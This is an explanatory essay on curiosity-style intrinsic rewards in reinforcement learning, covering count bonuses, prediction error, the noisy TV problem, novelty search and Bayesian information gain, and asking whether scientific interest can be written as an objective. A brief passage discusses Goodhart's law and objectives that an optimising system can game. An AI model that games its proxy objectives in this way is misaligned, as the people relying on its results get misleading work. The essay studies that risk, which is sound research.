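# Curiosity rewards for AI and whether scientific interest can be written as an objective function

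## What the objective would have to capture

Artificial curiosity is the attempt to make a machine explore by rewarding it for encountering something new, failing to predict something or learning something, whether or not this helps with any task. Researchers have worked on it since about 1990, with simulated learners, robots and programs that play video games. Some now want to give a similar drive to AI systems that do scientific research. Doing so would require a formula for scientific interest, meaning whatever makes a scientist judge a question worth pursuing before anyone knows its answer or use.

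### Rewards, objectives and beliefs

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. It gradually adjusts how it chooses actions to increase its total reward. The quantity that such a system tries to increase is called an objective function. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on planning experiments, defines an objective function as a function f that assigns a real number f(x) to every option x in a set. Optimizing means finding the option with the best number. In reinforcement learning, each option is a whole way of behaving, and f(x) is the average total reward it brings.

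An extrinsic reward, such as a game score, is given for success at a task set from outside, and it often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, give the example of Super Mario, where a player must make many moves to finish a level and cannot easily tell along the way which of them helped. Programmers therefore add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience or learning. In the version Krenn and Champion describe, the agent tries to predict the consequences of its actions and gets more reward where it predicts badly, so it heads for the parts of the game it does not yet understand. Agents with this reward learned to play many computer games without relying on the score.

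Other intrinsic rewards depend on what the agent believes. In this literature, a belief is a set of probabilities over the possible answers to a question. The prior is the belief before an observation, and the posterior is the belief after it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each answer by the probability of the observation if that answer were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. For example, suppose a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a water sample contains lead. Her test comes out positive for 80% of contaminated samples and 20% of clean ones. A positive result raises her probability of lead from 50% to 80%.

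### Novelty, surprise, curiosity and interest

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who supplied much of the modern vocabulary of curiosity in the 1950s and 1960s, distinguished "perceptual" curiosity, which draws an animal or a person toward new stimuli and weakens as they become familiar, from "epistemic" curiosity, a drive to acquire knowledge. He thought conflict could trigger curiosity as well as novelty. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) explains that conflict, in his sense, occurs when an observation calls up two or more incompatible responses and the brain lacks the information to decide between them. By that definition, a familiar object can also provoke curiosity. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) points out that novelty alone is a poor guide to what is worth learning,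 because a new thing may contain nothing useful or general, and an agent that seeks only new things can get stuck where there is nothing to learn.

Surprise depends on how an observation relates to a belief. A licence plate that a driver has never seen before is new, but it changes no belief the driver cares about. Computer scientists use two measures of surprise, which give different values even in simple cases. Surprisal is the improbability of an observation under the agent's current model, measured in bits. Information gain, also called Bayesian surprise, is how far the belief moves from prior to posterior. The chemist's positive result had a probability of one half, so its surprisal is 1 bit, but moving the belief from 50% to 80% gives only about 0.28 bits of information gain. Krenn and Champion doubt that either measure captures the emotion that psychologists and philosophers describe.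 They cite a study of more than two hundred scientists in which surprise often had an aesthetic side, a feeling of elegance in an unexpected fit.

Curiosity comes before the answer, while surprise comes with it. Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) explains curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. This fits the finding that people are most curious about questions on which they are moderately confident, since someone who knows nothing of a subject cannot see what is missing, and someone who knows the answer has no gap to notice. Ady and colleagues think "information gap" is too vague to program and suggest starting from the "known unknown". A reader who wonders how a dark fluid got onto a white wall in a novel does not know the story, but knows what fluids and walls are and can use those concepts to describe what the right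 answer would have to fit. A machine would need a similar description to recognize when it had satisfied its curiosity.

Twenty years after the original paper, Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, wrote the information gap as a utility, a number for how good a state is for the person in it. They let utility depend on what people believe and on how much attention they pay to each question, as well as on material outcomes. The desire to learn an answer then splits into three parts: the value of the answer for later decisions, the effect of drawing attention to a pleasant or unpleasant subject, and curiosity. They define curiosity as

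curiosity about a question = Σ p(a) · u(belief after learning a) − u(present belief)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, p(a) is the prior probability of each, u is utility, and attention stays fixed. Golman and Loewenstein assume that people prefer certainty to uncertainty, other things being equal, so the quantity can be positive when the answer would change no decision at all. The attention term can outweigh it, which is how they explain people who decline a free medical test. One limit matters a good deal for science. Golman and Loewenstein mostly take the list of questions a person is aware of as given by the environment, so their formula values questions that someone has already thought to ask and does not supply new ones.

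Dubey and Griffiths started from usefulness instead. Let p be the probability that a person will need to respond to some item in the future, and h the number of times the person has met it. Confidence in the right response grows as 1 − e^(−h), quickly at first and then slowly. Curiosity is the rate at which one more exposure would raise the chance of responding correctly when the need arises:

curiosity = p · e^(−h)

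If need has nothing to do with past exposure, p is a constant and curiosity is highest for the newest items, as in the novelty theories. If people tend to need what they have often met, p rises with h, the formula becomes proportional to h · e^(−h), and curiosity peaks at h = 1, where confidence is about 63%. That gives the hump that Loewenstein's theory predicts. To test this, Dubey and Griffiths showed 298 people 40 trivia questions and let them reveal each answer by waiting ten seconds, before a paid quiz. They told some participants that the quiz would favour questions they were already confident about and told others that it would draw questions at random. They report that the relation between curiosity and confidence changed as the model predicted. Trivia questions have answers that somebody already knows, so the result may not carry over to research. Still, it makes it harder to justify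 deriving a single fixed curve from human behaviour and building it into a machine. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo make a related complaint in *Quantifying Curiosity*, that earlier experiments had typically confounded surprise with expected information gain and other possible causes of curiosity.

Interest also depends on the observer. Krenn and Champion, drawing on the psychologist Paul Silvia, describe it as a combination of high "novelty-complexity" and high comprehensibility. The thing must be new and intricate, and the person must feel able to understand it. A page of random digits is new and as complex as anything can be, but it interests nobody because there is nothing in it to understand.

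### Computable aims, and who chooses them

Krenn, a physicist whose programs design quantum experiments, and Champion, a philosopher of science, want to turn aims such as curiosity, surprise, interest and understanding into "computable, nonanthropocentric objectives", which a machine could calculate and which would apply equally to people and machines. Earlier work gives some basis for their optimism. In 2013 a team at IBM built Chef Watson, which scored a recipe's novelty by how much it would change a statistical model of existing recipes, and its usefulness by how pleasant its flavour was predicted to be. Maximizing combinations of the two scores produced many dishes that professional chefs ranked as new and pleasant. Krenn's own group based a program called Theseus on the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can see the consequences of a theory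 without exact calculation. Theseus therefore expressed its designs for optical experiments as simplified graphs, and the physicists could then apply an idea from one solution to cases the program had not solved.

Chef Watson, however, could use large tables of human pleasantness ratings, and no comparable scale exists for the worth of a scientific question. Krenn and Champion have more than four thousand research ideas that scientists rated for interest in a survey called SciMuse, but they write that they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. Comprehensibility is also hard to define without reference to a particular reader. An AI system that Krenn built with two other physicists found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of analysis, the physicists could not say what the underlying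 idea was. A formula containing comprehensibility would score those designs low for a human and perhaps high for some machine, so a definition that doesn't refer to humans leaves open whose comprehension counts.

Battleday and Gershman (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence for science* that optimization is the "easy problem" of science, however much engineering it takes, and that the hard problem is deciding what to optimize. They compare STAHLp, a 1986 program that "discovered" oxygen, with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. The programmers gave STAHLp two premises: that mercury consists of mercury-calx (mercury oxide) and phlogiston, the substance that metals supposedly lost on heating, and that mercury-calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. The program derived a contradiction and repaired it by adding oxygen to the first premise. Before Lavoisier had an equation to balance, he had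 to decide that air belonged in chemistry at all, which most continental chemists would have denied, and then account for its weight along with that of the solids. Battleday and Gershman find the same pattern in AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Before any training began, its designers chose to set aside the older problem of how a protein moves into its folded shape and to predict only the final shape, for which they had abundant data.

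On this view, taste comes before the objective, because something must first determine "what kind of patterns are interesting, important, and useful". This is a strong argument against a formula that only scores questions someone else has listed, but a weaker one against Krenn and Champion's larger hope, because Battleday and Gershman themselves recommend studying how scientists find problems until someone can formalize the process.

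Later systems have tried to automate part of the search. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes agents that revise their own objectives, on the grounds that scientists still find these by manual trial and error. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models write 42 objectives for judging programs that solve a kind of logic puzzle, and gave more weight to objectives whose rankings agreed with the rest. They measured each program by the largest puzzle size, in variables, at which it solved more than half of the test cases. The starting program reached 453. The evolving set of objectives led to programs that reached 1,280 in one run and 1,810 in another, while a single fixed objective supplied by an expert led to 2,560 in one run and 640 in another with the same configuration. With so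 few runs, it is hard to say which approach is better. Zhang and colleagues also chose the measure of puzzle size by hand, and they concede that optimizing the objective itself "pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level".

### Four tests for a candidate

An agent would have to be able to compute the objective before the research is done. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists six requirements for a useful question: nobody has settled it, some observation, experiment or proof could in principle answer it, it connects to existing knowledge, the answer would have consequences, it is specific enough to guide work, and it is important enough to justify the resources it would take. Judging several of these involves forecasting. An agent can grade finished research with a score that depends on the result, but to choose research it needs the expected score, which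 will be only as accurate as the agent's beliefs.

The objective could rank questions as experienced scientists do or as later results justify, and these rankings can differ. Krenn and Champion remark that a discovery sometimes looks obvious in hindsight although everyone had overlooked it. A formula fitted to scientists' judgements would copy such oversights. Later results take longer to arrive and exist only for questions that somebody pursued. There may also be no single ranking to match. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a trial with six measures of a candidate's promise in which 139 of 441 candidates were undominated, meaning that no rival did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Fixed weights would have put all 441 in order, but science has no standard for weighing, for example, unexplored territory against strength of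 evidence, so whoever writes a single objective function has to invent the weights.

The objective would have to lead a system to good questions even when the system maximizes it hard. Any formula for interest will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people want, and by Goodhart's law a proxy can lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Zhang and colleagues give a mild example in which an objective that rewards low compute use on small puzzles can favour programs that perform badly on large ones. A formula might match scientists' judgments on every question they would ordinarily consider but fail on the strange ones that a powerful search finds.

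The objective would have to account for choices that look useless. *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites experiments in which people made real sacrifices to learn things they had no practical use for. Scientists do something similar. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday, saw that a mould in a dirty dish was holding back the bacteria around it, and investigated, which eventually led to penicillin. An objective that counted only foreseeable use might well have scored washing the dish higher. It would be just as easy to make the objective too loose, since one that rewarded every odd choice would give no reason to study Fleming's mould rather than any other dirty dish.

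### Three instruments

Suppose an agent can read any of three instruments, one reading at a time. Each reading is a 0 or a 1, and no outside task depends on the results.

- Instrument A always reads 0.
- Instrument B gives fair random bits. Each reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever came before, and the agent knows this.
- Instrument C has a hidden setting that never changes. In one setting it gives 1 with probability 0.9, in the other with probability 0.1. The agent knows that these are the two possibilities and at the start thinks them equally likely.

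## Rewarding novelty and prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward for an agent facing the three instruments depends only on how often it has already used each one. This count bonus is

bonus = β / √N

where N is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state, and β is a constant that the programmer picks. The square root comes from statistics. When someone estimates an average from N samples, the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are roughest. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that this link makes it possible to prove limits on how far such an agent falls short of the best behaviour. They also cite a proof that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N explores too little for a guarantee of this kind.

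If β is 1 and N includes the current reading, the first reading of an instrument earns a reward of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The rewards are the same for A, B and C, so the agent reads the instruments in rotation. It never gets stuck on A or B, but it spends two thirds of its time on them and can learn nothing from either. Spending time this way may be tolerable when a reading takes a second, but not when it takes a month of laboratory time.

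### Counts for pictures

Counting fails when the agent sees through a camera or a game screen, because exactly the same picture hardly ever appears twice. N is then zero for almost everything, and the bonus cannot separate a slightly shifted view of a familiar room from a room the agent has never entered. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They compute it from a density model, a program that learns from past pictures how probable any given picture is. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a picture when it appears, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on that picture once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n, where n is the total number of pictures so far, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

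pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns a picture a probability of 0.02. The pseudo-count is about 2 if seeing the picture once more raises that probability to 0.03, and about 20 if it rises only to 0.021. A picture counts as familiar when seeing it again hardly changes the model. The agent's bonus was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite, at 0.5, for an entirely new picture.

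Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked upward for 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The cars were in different places each time the chicken got across, so the images of its arrival varied. The pseudo-count for arriving was nearly zero the first time and then, on average, increased with the real number of arrivals. But it was only a fraction of that number, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for arriving and for being at the starting point didn't match the real ratio.

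The theory needs a well-behaved density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which substitutes a stronger model, notes that the model's learning rate must decay over time. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) object that the link to true counts relies on strong assumptions, such as a stable distribution of states. An agent that explores successfully keeps changing which states it sees. The Freeway trial partly addresses this objection because alternating between waiting and walking changed the mix of pictures, but the experimenters had fixed that behaviour in advance.

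### Paying for mistakes

Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea behind the Super Mario example, rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. The agent has a world model, a program that takes the present state and an action and predicts what will come next. After each action the agent receives the size of the model's error as its reward and trains the model on what happened. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

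reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

where the double bars stand for distance. As the model improves in one place, the reward there falls and the agent moves on. The title of one of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers speaks of "curiosity and boredom", and the boredom is this fall in reward. He also proposed paying for the improvement in prediction instead of the error, which is the origin of learning-progress rewards.

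The error is easy to calculate for the three instruments if it is measured as surprisal. The table gives the expected surprisal of the next reading, in bits, for an agent that uses Bayes' rule.

| Readings already taken from that instrument | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Very many | 0 | 1 | 0.469 |

Instrument A never surprises the agent. Instrument B gives 1 bit of surprisal at every reading, because experience can't improve on a guess of 50%. Instrument C starts at 1 bit because the agent doesn't know the setting, then falls toward an average of 0.469 bits as the agent learns it, since the 10% of odd readings still occur by chance. Squared error ranks the instruments the same way, staying at 0.25 for B and falling from 0.25 toward 0.09 for C.

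An agent that maximizes expected surprisal is at first indifferent between B and C. If it happens to try C, the next reading of C offers only 0.68 bits, so it switches to B. It has no reason to return, because C can never offer more than 1 bit. It ends up watching random digits, with a 10% chance of being wrong about C's setting. Ady and colleagues adopt Berlyne's distinction between exploring to learn something specific and exploring to relieve boredom or increase stimulation. By that distinction, this agent is only seeking stimulation, because its reward gives it no reason to resolve its remaining uncertainty about the setting.

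### The noisy TV problem

The attraction of B is a simple case of the noisy TV problem. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, credit Schmidhuber with the example of an agent watching white noise on a television. The agent can't predict the pixels, so a reward for prediction error never runs out. A reward based on counting how often each picture has appeared has the same weakness, because every picture is new.

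*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) separates four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information it needs or be too simple for the pattern, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only error from the first cause is a useful guide to exploration, but the agent receives a single number that combines all four. Instrument B's error comes entirely from randomness from the start. Instrument C's error has a mixture of causes, and the part due to too few examples disappears with practice.

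The television problem can also arise from randomness in an agent's own actions. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with this kind of reward on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms full of traps. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across. A robot with slightly unreliable wheels could get stuck in a similar way. As recently as 2026, *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* described the preference for unpredictable observations over useful consequences as a central trap of prediction-error curiosity.

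### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the noise before measuring the prediction error. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of each leaf, and the leaves don't affect it. In their view, a good description of the scene would leave out the leaves but include whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car someone else is driving.

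Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns such a description with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers to reduce an error. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each picture s into a short list of numbers, the features φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive pictures and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task pushes the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the action.
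3. A forward model takes the present features and the action and predicts the next features.
4. The agent's reward is (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖², where η is a scaling constant.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which extends the design, notes that in the original only the action-guessing task trains the encoder. If the encoder were trained only to make prediction easy, it could give every picture the same description, and the forward model would never be wrong. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent still learned to reach its goal in a simple 3D game, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled.

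This repair works when the noise has nothing to do with the agent's actions. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. They tested the second case with a simulated car that had an extra control, which froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. An agent rewarded for errors in inverse-dynamics features visited about 91% of the regions the experimenters had marked out when the extra control was absent, and about 13% when it was present. This is probably because the noise shows which control the agent used, so the encoder learns to keep it.

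A second difficulty matters more for science. The training task does not require the encoder to keep anything that the agent's actions do not influence. The encoder might even discard the other driver's car, which Pathak and colleagues want it to keep. Suppose that the agent's display shows the name of the instrument it has chosen next to the reading. The name is enough to identify the action, so the encoder can discard the reading. The agent then stops earning reward from instrument B, but also from instrument C, whose setting it can discover but not change, just as an astronomer can study a supernova but not influence it.

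### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda and colleagues kept prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, Random Network Distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network has random internal numbers that never change, so it converts each picture into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the pictures the agent has seen and learns to produce the same list. The reward is

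reward = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

where x is the picture now in front of the agent. The predictor does well on pictures like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error measures unfamiliarity. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on fresh examples of that digit fell as the number rose. In principle a very good learner could copy the target perfectly on every possible picture, which would leave no reward for anything new. They saw no sign of this with ordinary training.

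The target's output depends only on the picture, and the target can have the same form as the predictor, so the predictor can learn it. This removes randomness and an inadequate model as causes of error. If the agent's whole observation is a single digit, the predictor soon learns to match the target on both 0 and 1, and instrument B no longer gives a reward. But the method doesn't involve predicting the next reading, so instrument C stops giving a reward just as soon, whether or not the agent has worked out its setting.

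Static on a large screen remains a problem because each frame differs from the last. Bhaskara and Wang built a small test of this, a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half of the grid always show the same pattern, while those in the other half change at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the agent's world model's error in predicting the fixed patterns. The error was 2.35 for an agent that moved at random and 7.11 for one rewarded for raw prediction error. With Random Network Distillation, it was 2.22 when the input was the agent's position on the grid and 6.84 when the input was the pixels.

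The size of the reward is also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues object that it is a distance in an arbitrary space and that how fast it declines depends on the details of training. Their alternative adds random noise with variance σ² to the target's output. After n visits to a state, the best available prediction is the average of the n noisy outputs, and the expected squared distance of that average from the true mean is σ²/n. One part of the bonus therefore falls with the number of visits, as a count-based bonus does. The other part depends on how far the predictor still is from the best prediction, so the bonus still depends partly on the details of training.

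Rarity can also be a poor guide. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often spent its time jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive.

### Subtracting the noise

A more direct fix is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and reward only the rest. One way is to train several world models and reward the agent for how much their predictions disagree. On instrument B, every model eventually settles on a probability of one half, so the disagreement disappears even though the surprisal remains. Training several models takes more computing, and the method only partly protects against noise. In the car experiment of Hou and colleagues, coverage with this reward fell from 91% to 61% when the agent could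 switch on the noise.

Bhaskara and Wang subtract the error that would remain after unlimited training:

reward = present error − error that no further training would remove

Schmidhuber's original reward is the special case in which the second term is zero, as it would be in a world without chance. With the second term included, the first reading of instrument A is worth 0 bits, that of B is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and that of C is worth 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The agent goes to C, and the reward there fades as it learns the setting. Outside this example, the remaining error is unknown, so Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate it from the errors the world model makes just after each update. On their grid, this agent finished with an error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given the true noise level.

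These results come from a single toy world, and some are puzzling. A reward based on exact visit counts led to an error of 5.59, much worse than Random Network Distillation on grid positions, although both reward reaching rarely visited cells, so small implementation choices may matter as much as the principle behind the reward.

Some errors in the estimate also don't correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning, gathers more data and improves the estimate, as Bhaskara and Wang point out. If it overestimates the noise, the reward there looks low and the agent may not come back. The estimate also depends on the agent's model. Suppose the bits of instrument B came from a short formula that the model was too simple to represent. The critic would settle at 1 bit and the agent would leave. Bhaskara and Wang count this as efficient, since a limited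 model should work on what it can learn. In research, however, the agent would abandon the regularities that need a new kind of theory.

Other repairs reward information gain or learning progress, which set the noise aside by measuring a change in the agent's beliefs or predictions.

### Novelty search and the choice of distance

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced novelty search in 2008, dropped the goal altogether. Their method is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate programs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Normally "best" means closest to some goal. In novelty search it means behaving least like the rest of the population and like an archive of earlier behaviour:

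novelty of x = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

where k is a small number that the experimenter chooses. Suppose the programs steer robots through a maze, and the behaviour of each is the place where its robot stops. If the algorithm selected for closeness to the exit, the population could collect in a dead end right beside it. Under novelty search that dead end loses its value once several robots have stopped there, and selection favours robots that stop somewhere else, even if that takes them further from the exit for a while.

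Someone has to decide what counts as behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. If behaviour is only where a robot stops, two robots that reach the same place by different routes count as the same, but if it is the whole path, even a slight wobble counts as new. The choice can also bring back the noisy TV problem. Suppose each program takes a long series of readings from one of the three instruments, and the distance between two programs is the share of places at which their series differ. Two series from A never differ, two from C differ in 18% of places, and two from B differ in about half, so selection will favour programs that read B. If behaviour is instead the number of times a program used each instrument, the randomness no longer affects the distance.

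Recent exploration rewards use a similar idea within a single agent's lifetime, comparing each state with those in the agent's memory. Hou and colleagues list several ways to measure the distance between states, including ordinary geometric distance and the time needed to get from one to the other. They tested a reward based on this time on a task with one fixed and one random transition between pictures of digits, and it kept rewarding the random transition more.

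### What counts as new

Counts have the same difficulty, since an agent can count experiences only after something has determined which ones are the same. The count bonus at the start of this section treated all readings of one instrument as the same. Suppose the agent instead treats each block of ten readings as a state. In 100 blocks, instrument A shows one state, C shows about 33 different ones on average, and B shows about 95. The same bonus formula now draws the agent to random noise.

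Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, divide sorting into two tasks. The system has to recognize the same state from different viewpoints, such as an apple seen from the side and from above. It also has to group different states by what they share, because there are too many to explore one at a time. Some programs do this by putting similar pictures into one bin before counting them. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another method, which computes pseudo-counts from features of a state. Jaegle and colleagues report that in primates, neurons in a high-level visual area respond less to a picture they have already responded to, and that the reduction partly carries over to similar pictures. So for the brain, too, familiarity comes in degrees and depends on how the brain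 represents what it sees.

The share of observations that count as new depends on the representation, ranging from all of them if it separates any two to none if it merges them all. The useful level of detail depends on which differences matter, and counting observations can't determine that. For instance, two mirror-image forms of a drug have the same atoms joined by the same bonds, yet they can act differently in the body. A novelty reward that records only atoms and bonds would treat the second form as already known. A chemist who knew about the difference could add handedness to the representation, but without that addition, the reward gives a program no incentive to look for it.

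## Rewarding information gain

An agent rewarded for information gain gets no reward for an observation that doesn't change its beliefs, however rare or unpredictable the observation is. Lindley proposed information gain as a way to compare experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), building on Claude Shannon's definition of information as a reduction in uncertainty. He intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, which is close to what an objective for scientific interest needs. Statisticians still use it widely to design experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010).

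### Lindley's measure

Let h be a hypothesis, p(h) its prior probability, and p(h | x) its posterior probability after an experiment gives the result x. Then

information gain from x = Σ p(h | x) · log₂ [ p(h | x) / p(h) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and the answer is in bits. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if no belief moves and positive otherwise. The chemist's 0.28 bits, for example, come from 0.8 · log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.4.

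To choose an experiment, the agent needs a value before it knows the result, so it averages the gain over the results it might get. The average simplifies to

expected information gain = H(X) − Σ p(h) · H(X | h)

where X is the result that the agent does not yet know. H(X) is the entropy of the agent's prediction, meaning the surprisal it expects on average. H(X | h) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew that h was true. The first term covers all the agent's uncertainty about the result, and the second covers the part that comes from chance.

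An agent that maximized H(X) alone would end up watching instrument B, as the agent rewarded for surprisal did. With the second term included, watching B earns no reward, because the agent already knows that the bits are fair and has no rival hypotheses to choose between. The first readings have the same values as under Bhaskara and Wang's reward, and the values of later readings of C depend on what the agent has seen.

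| Next reading | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.211 |
| Third, if the first two agreed | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Third, if the first two differed | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

The first reading of C makes the agent 90% confident in one of the settings. The second reading has an 82% chance of agreeing, which would raise the agent's confidence to 98.8%, and an 18% chance of disagreeing, which would return it to 50%. However many readings the agent takes, the expected gains from C can't add up to more than 1 bit, the entropy of its original belief, so the reward runs out as the agent answers the question.

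Unlike Bhaskara and Wang's method, this method needs no separate estimate of the noise, because each hypothesis specifies it. But it requires explicit hypotheses, and the information gain depends on them. Suppose the agent knew only that B gives 1 with some fixed probability, and thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first reading of B would give about 0.28 bits and the hundredth about 0.007, so the agent would study the noise for a while and then leave.

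Some researchers instead define the gain from a result as the fall in the entropy of the agent's belief. The two definitions have the same average, so an agent that plans ahead chooses the same experiments under either, but they can differ sharply for a single result. If the second reading of C contradicts the first, the agent's confidence drops from 90% to 50%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then +0.74 bits, while the entropy definition gives −0.53 bits because the agent is less certain than before. The entropy definition seems to create the wrong incentive for science, because a system rewarded after each result would lose points for finding evidence against a confident belief.

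Lindley thought that any theory of the information in an experiment would probably need Bayesian ideas. The later paper *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* tries to construct such a theory without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The rewards described below all include something that plays the role of a belief, though not always a Bayesian one.

### Computable versions

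An agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly when it has only two hypotheses. But a robot's world model may contain thousands of adjustable numbers, and every combination of their values is a separate hypothesis, so programmers have looked for substitutes that need less computation.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, studied an agent that moves between separate states. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, so the agent estimates it by counting. If it has tried an action 100 times and arrived in a particular state 20 times, it estimates that probability at 20%. Its reward at each step is the total change in these estimates. Storck and colleagues also tried rewarding the change in the entropy of the estimates, and a Kullback-Leibler distance between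 the new estimates and the old.

Their larger test had 100 states and 100 actions. In 99 of the states every action had a fixed result, and in the remaining state every action led to a random state. Almost everything worth learning was in that state, and the rewarded agent learned to return to it as quickly as possible. The researchers measured progress by the total entropy of the estimated probabilities, whose true value was about 460.5 using natural logarithms. The rewarded agent reached 459 after 26 million steps, while an agent that acted at random needed 1.6 billion.

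This method tracks changes in the agent's best guess, but not how unsure the agent is about it. Suppose an agent has read B and C about 100 times each and estimates their chances of giving a 1 at 50% and 90%. The next reading will change the two estimated probabilities for B by a total of 0.01, and those for C by 0.0036 on average, so the agent will prefer B, the noisier instrument. Storck and colleagues wanted this preference because they thought an agent should sample unpredictable outcomes more than predictable ones. The changes shrink as the counts grow, so the agent won't stay with the noisier instrument forever.

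Ten years later, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used the divergence between posterior and prior beliefs to study human attention, and called it Bayesian surprise. They calculated it for simple models of local image features, which stood in for the viewer's beliefs. Their measure scores data that have already arrived, so choosing what to look at next requires averaging it over possible results.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, applied the idea to simulated robots with continuous movements, for which a table of counts would be impossibly large. Their world model is a Bayesian neural network, in which each adjustable number has a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single value. A wide curve means that the agent is unsure. After each step, the program calculates how the curves would shift to account for the new observation, and the agent receives

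reward = task reward + η · KL(new belief ‖ old belief)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and η sets the strength of the curiosity. The exact posterior would require a sum over every possible network, so VIME uses the closest belief it can find in which all the bell curves are independent. This loses some knowledge. An observation might show, for example, that one of two numbers must be large without showing which, and independent curves can't represent that. VIME also divides each gain by a typical recent gain, so the agent's reward depends on whether a step was more informative than recent steps, and no longer measures bits.

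Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on tasks that gave no reward until the agent reached a goal, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. VIME reached the goal in most cases. Agents that explored by randomly varying their movements almost never did, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly. VIME's advantage over simpler methods is less clear. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a comparison in which a method that groups similar states and counts visits to each group did about as well as VIME on the car task, worse on a running robot, and better on a swimming robot that had to gather objects. None of these tasks included a deliberate source of noise, the condition in which information gain should help most.

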